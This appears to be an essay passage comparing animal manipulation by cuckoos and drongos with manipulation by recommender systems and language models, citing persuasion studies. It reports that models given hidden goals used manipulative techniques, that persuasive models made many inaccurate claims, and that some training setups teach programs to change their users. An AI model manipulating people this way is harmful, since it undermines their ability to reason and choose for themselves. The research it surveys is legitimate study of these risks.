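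| | Without theory of mind | With theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Meerkat helpers that suit the prey to the pups' begging calls | People who work out which links on a map a learner knows before giving advice |
| Manipulation | A cuckoo chick that begs like a whole brood of its foster parents' young | People who find out what a target knows and wants, then reveal only the facts that lead it to a worse choice |

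The example of manipulation with theory of mind comes from a persuasion experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Participants tried to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target was a program that knew five of the nine relevant facts and so preferred, for example, proposal C. With all nine facts, it would have preferred B. The persuader wanted A, which the program would choose only if it learned two particular facts but not the other two. To win, the persuader therefore had to leave the target worse off than it would have been with all nine facts.

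Persuaders who had to ask the program what it knew and liked won 29% of the time, about three times the rate expected from revealing facts at random. Finding out what someone doesn't know and withholding part of it is manipulation in the ordinary sense, even though no real person lost anything here.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. Definitions like this would exclude the cuckoo, since a nestling presumably does nothing deliberately in that sense. The mentalistic definition of teaching likewise excluded teachers without theory of mind, and the same reply applies. A reed warbler that raises a cuckoo instead of its own brood is harmed whether or not the cuckoo intends it.

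### Cuckoo chicks and the hosts' feeding rule

A common cuckoo chick removes its host's eggs or young, but it still has to get enough food from its foster parents. According to *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls*, a week-old cuckoo's begging can match the combined volume of a host brood. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes earlier work in which reed warblers responded to these calls as strongly as to a full nest of their own young.

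A week-old cuckoo chick probably knows nothing about a warbler's mind, and it doesn't need to. Past warblers fed some cuckoo chicks more than others, and natural selection preserved the calls that got more food.

The great spotted cuckoo continues this behavior after leaving the nest. *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults* reports that young cuckoos survived well when researchers moved them far from the magpies that had raised them. In another experiment, magpies other than the foster parents provided 43% of the feeds. Adult birds often attack unrelated young that beg from them, so a general willingness to feed begging young doesn't explain these results.

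Anyone who can produce the cue for a teaching rule can trigger the rule. Calls played through a loudspeaker led meerkat helpers to bring live prey to pups that couldn't handle it, and some pupils got a tutoring system to give them answers by pressing the hint button. If a system moves a pupil up a level after three right answers, an older sister can get her brother moved up by typing the answers for him. A teacher with a model of what the brother knows might notice that the answers were better than expected.

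### Drongos and their false alarms

The fork-tailed drongo, a black bird, follows two species that teach, meerkats and pied babblers, around the Kalahari Desert and steals their food. For *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (2014), Flower, Gribble and Ridley watched 64 drongos for almost 850 hours and saw 688 attempted thefts.

Much of the time, a drongo helps the animals feeding near it. It gives an alarm when it sees a predator, so they spend less time on the lookout and find more food. But when one of them finds something large, the drongo may give an alarm when there is no predator, then take the food that the other animal drops as it runs for cover. Stolen food makes up 23% of what drongos eat, by weight. The victims may still be better off over a whole day, even though they lose a meal to each false alarm.

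An average drongo has 17 alarm calls. Of the 51 kinds that researchers have recorded in false alarms, 45 imitate other species. To find out what this variety achieves, Flower and colleagues gave babblers food and played them drongos' calls. The babblers took longer to resume eating after an imitated alarm than after one of the drongo's own. When 22 babblers heard the same call three times, 20 minutes apart, they reacted less strongly to the third. When the third call was different, they reacted as strongly as before.

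In 151 repeated attempts to steal food from the same target, wild drongos changed their call 74% of the time. They were more likely to change calls after a failed attempt, and the next attempt succeeded more often when they had changed calls.

One could credit the drongo with realising that the babbler no longer believes it. But three rules would produce the same behaviour:

- If the target finds a large piece of food, give an alarm call.
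- If the target drops the food, take it.
- If the theft fails, use a different call next time.

The last rule is the simplest kind of trial and error. Frequent changes alone don't require even that, since a drongo that picked each call at random from 17 would change calls 94% of the time. Random choice would not explain why changes depend on failure, but the evidence that they do is fairly thin (p = 0.039). The evidence that changing calls helps in the wild is also fairly thin (p = 0.045, from 60 attempts), although the babblers' response to recorded calls makes it believable.

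The way drongos choose alarm calls fits a rule better than insight. Drongos that can imitate a target's own alarm use it more on that target than on others. Yet babblers were no slower to recover from a starling's alarm than from a babbler's, so a drongo that understood babblers would have little reason to prefer the babbler alarm. Flower and colleagues suggest that copying the target may be a good rule of thumb for a bird with many kinds of victim. They note that researchers have taken such flexible deception as evidence of something like theory of mind, but that similar behaviour can have different causes in different species.

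An experiment could let the drongo's false alarm work but prevent the theft, for instance by tying down the food so that the babbler drops it but the drongo can't carry it off. A drongo that tracks what the babbler believes should then repeat the call, because the babbler believed it, while one that only registers whether it got the food should switch to a different call. Until someone tries this, the cuckoo is the safer example of manipulation without theory of mind.

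### Software that learns to change its users

Trial and error can also lead software to exploit people without anyone intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a program that recommends articles and gets a score for predicting which ones users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict.

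They reduced the problem to a toy version with no users. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so it should always predict zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero next time. The bad prediction adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error but removes all of the other number's variance, so it reduces the total error if that variance is sufficiently above 0.25.

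With ordinary training, the program didn't exploit this, because each prediction got credit only for its immediate result. The researchers then added a common technique that trains several copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this technique, the programs often learned to make the bad prediction. Each program consisted only of its two predictions, so it couldn't have contained a model of anything.

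The same change in training made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further in a simulated news service. Because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations changed its users, we can't use it to measure how much real recommendations change people.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users of the social network X to spend about seven weeks of 2023 on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among the 1,206 who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more, and their opinions moved to the right, though their party allegiance didn't change. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

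Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the activist accounts the algorithm led them to.

Other researchers doubt that feeds matter this much. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) altered YouTube recommendations in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. The new recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their policy views. The seven-week exposure on X was longer, which may explain some of the difference.

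In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi describes the shift in users' positions as a by-product of promoting whatever holds people's attention, not as persuasion. He is probably right, which makes X a weak example of political manipulation. X better illustrates how a system can change people's opinions while optimizing for something else, a risk that should worry designers more.

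X's feed ranks posts separately for each user, so it isn't mind-blind in the strict sense. It presumably resembles a tutor that estimates how likely a pupil is to have mastered a skill, except that it estimates how likely a user is to be interested in a post.

A model of people can be part of the safeguard. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that recommenders trained on long-term results have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. It proposes learning from past data how users' preferences change, predicting how a new recommender would shift them, and penalising shifts outside a range considered safe. Safe shifts might be those that would have happened anyway. The method has worked in simulations, but a designer who refuses on principle to model users can't use it.

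### Streaks and reminders

A program that learns nothing can still influence its users. Suppose a language app counts how many days in a row someone has done a lesson, and sends a reminder every evening until they do one. Many people hate to lose a long streak, and the app can exploit this without representing it.

Whether this is manipulation depends on how much the learner gains from the lessons. A reminder that gets someone to practise helps them. But a learner with a 200-day streak and no time tonight can save it by repeating the easiest lesson in the course, so the company gains another day of use while the learner gains almost nothing. To find out which case is typical, the company could give the streak to a random half of new users and compare their days of use and test scores with those of the other half. If the streak raises use but not scores, it benefits the company rather than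 the learners.

### Persuasion without much tailoring

A common worry about persuasive AI is that it will study a person and find the argument that works on them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this tailoring adds to persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds.

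Some models had information about the person, including their opinion, their reasons for it and sometimes details such as age and political party. Having this information shifted opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average. No method of tailoring added more than one percentage point.

Other changes had much larger effects. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Differences in training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%.

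These models may still have needed a model of people. One training method used a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change the person's opinion most, given the conversation so far. Kumar and Garrabrant would call that a human model. Any chatbot, tailored or not, can also respond to what the other person types.

The closest thing to a mind-blind persuader in these experiments was a 200-word text that a language model had written in advance. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than the text, which implies a shift of about 7 points from the text alone. So a message that couldn't respond to its reader had most of the effect of a conversation. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found even less benefit from adapting, since neither tailored messages nor interactive chats did much better than one generic message.

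Language models' persuasive advantage over people also seems to come from quantity. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set models against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 4.1 points more after the debaters had practised against them. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. If the models had been better at reading people, they should have kept some of their lead in short messages.

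Moore and colleagues found something similar with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. It won only 6% of the time against the program that had to be questioned. When people played the same role, o3 asked them almost nothing and won 51% of the time, compared with 34% for human persuaders (a gap that could be chance). So o3 could persuade people without finding out what they thought. The result isn't good evidence of manipulation, because the people almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made from the same facts.

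Some studies have found more benefit from tailoring. MIT News reported in 2023 that political ads tailored to one attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the single most promising ad. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored charity appeals raised more than generic ones in one of two studies. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones, so a mistaken model of the target can be worse than none. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes larger studies as similarly split on whether tailoring helps.

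The quality of the information may matter. Kellogg Insight suggests that demographic details are too broad to be much use, and that people's values and preferences would be a better guide. That is plausible, but some models in the 2025 experiments were given people's own explanations of their opinions and still gained less than a point.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Most of these experiments measured persuasion, which can be legitimate. Akbulut and colleagues call persuasion rational when it offers facts and reasons that the other person can weigh. By this standard, a model that changes someone's mind with ten true and relevant facts has done nothing wrong.

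The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When instructed to focus on facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Few people can check that many claims during a chat, so such a model misleads people without needing any information about them.

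However, false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation more directly, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as steering people towards one side of a policy question, and in one condition told it to use specific manipulative techniques. The model used them, and people's beliefs and behaviour changed. But how often it used such techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed, so counting them is a poor way to estimate the harm a system will do.

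### Where a fixed trick stops working

Animals can resist being manipulated by false alarms. Siberian jays sometimes give false warnings to get at a neighbour's food, and Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, found that breeding jays flee sooner after warnings from former group members than after warnings from neighbours or strangers. Tufted capuchin monkeys also give false alarms around food, but listeners often ignore them, according to *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012).

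Tricks can also fail on the wrong target. African cuckoos resemble hawks, and they can't change their appearance when the resemblance doesn't work on a host. *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry* reports that it doesn't work on fork-tailed drongos, one of the cuckoo's hosts.

A manipulator that understands its target can do better. The program in Moore and colleagues' first experiment did not respond to charm, rhetoric or the sheer number of facts. When the researchers showed o3 the program's information and preferences, o3's success rate rose from 6% to 65%. Newer models may need less help. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to move characters and objects between rooms so that a character would end up with a particular belief. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, more often than the human participants.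 Both models and people did worse when the belief had to be false, because that requires hiding some things as well as showing others. But the models had full information about what the characters had seen, so they never had to find out what anyone thought, which o3 had failed to do.

A designer therefore has some reason to prefer a fixed, mind-blind tutor. If its rules don't exploit a pupil's fear of losing a streak, it won't learn to do so, and it won't develop a new approach when a pupil ignores its reminders. But a fixed message can still manipulate many people if it is sent widely enough. One that fools one person in a thousand will fool a thousand people in a million, and the sender loses almost nothing when the others see through it.

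The other limit is that a mind-blind policy can still change. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo usually grows up in the nests of superb fairy-wrens, and its newly hatched chicks beg much as fairy-wren chicks do. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes what happened when researchers moved some cuckoo chicks to the nests of another species, the buff-rumped thornbill. Over the following days, the cuckoos' calls changed until they closely resembled those of thornbill chicks. A chick could manage this by varying its calls and repeating whichever brought the most food. A language app could do the same with its reminders, trying different wordings and keeping those that brought people back. If the most effective wording made lonely people feel guilty, nothing in the app would represent loneliness or guilt, and the designer might not notice the effect.
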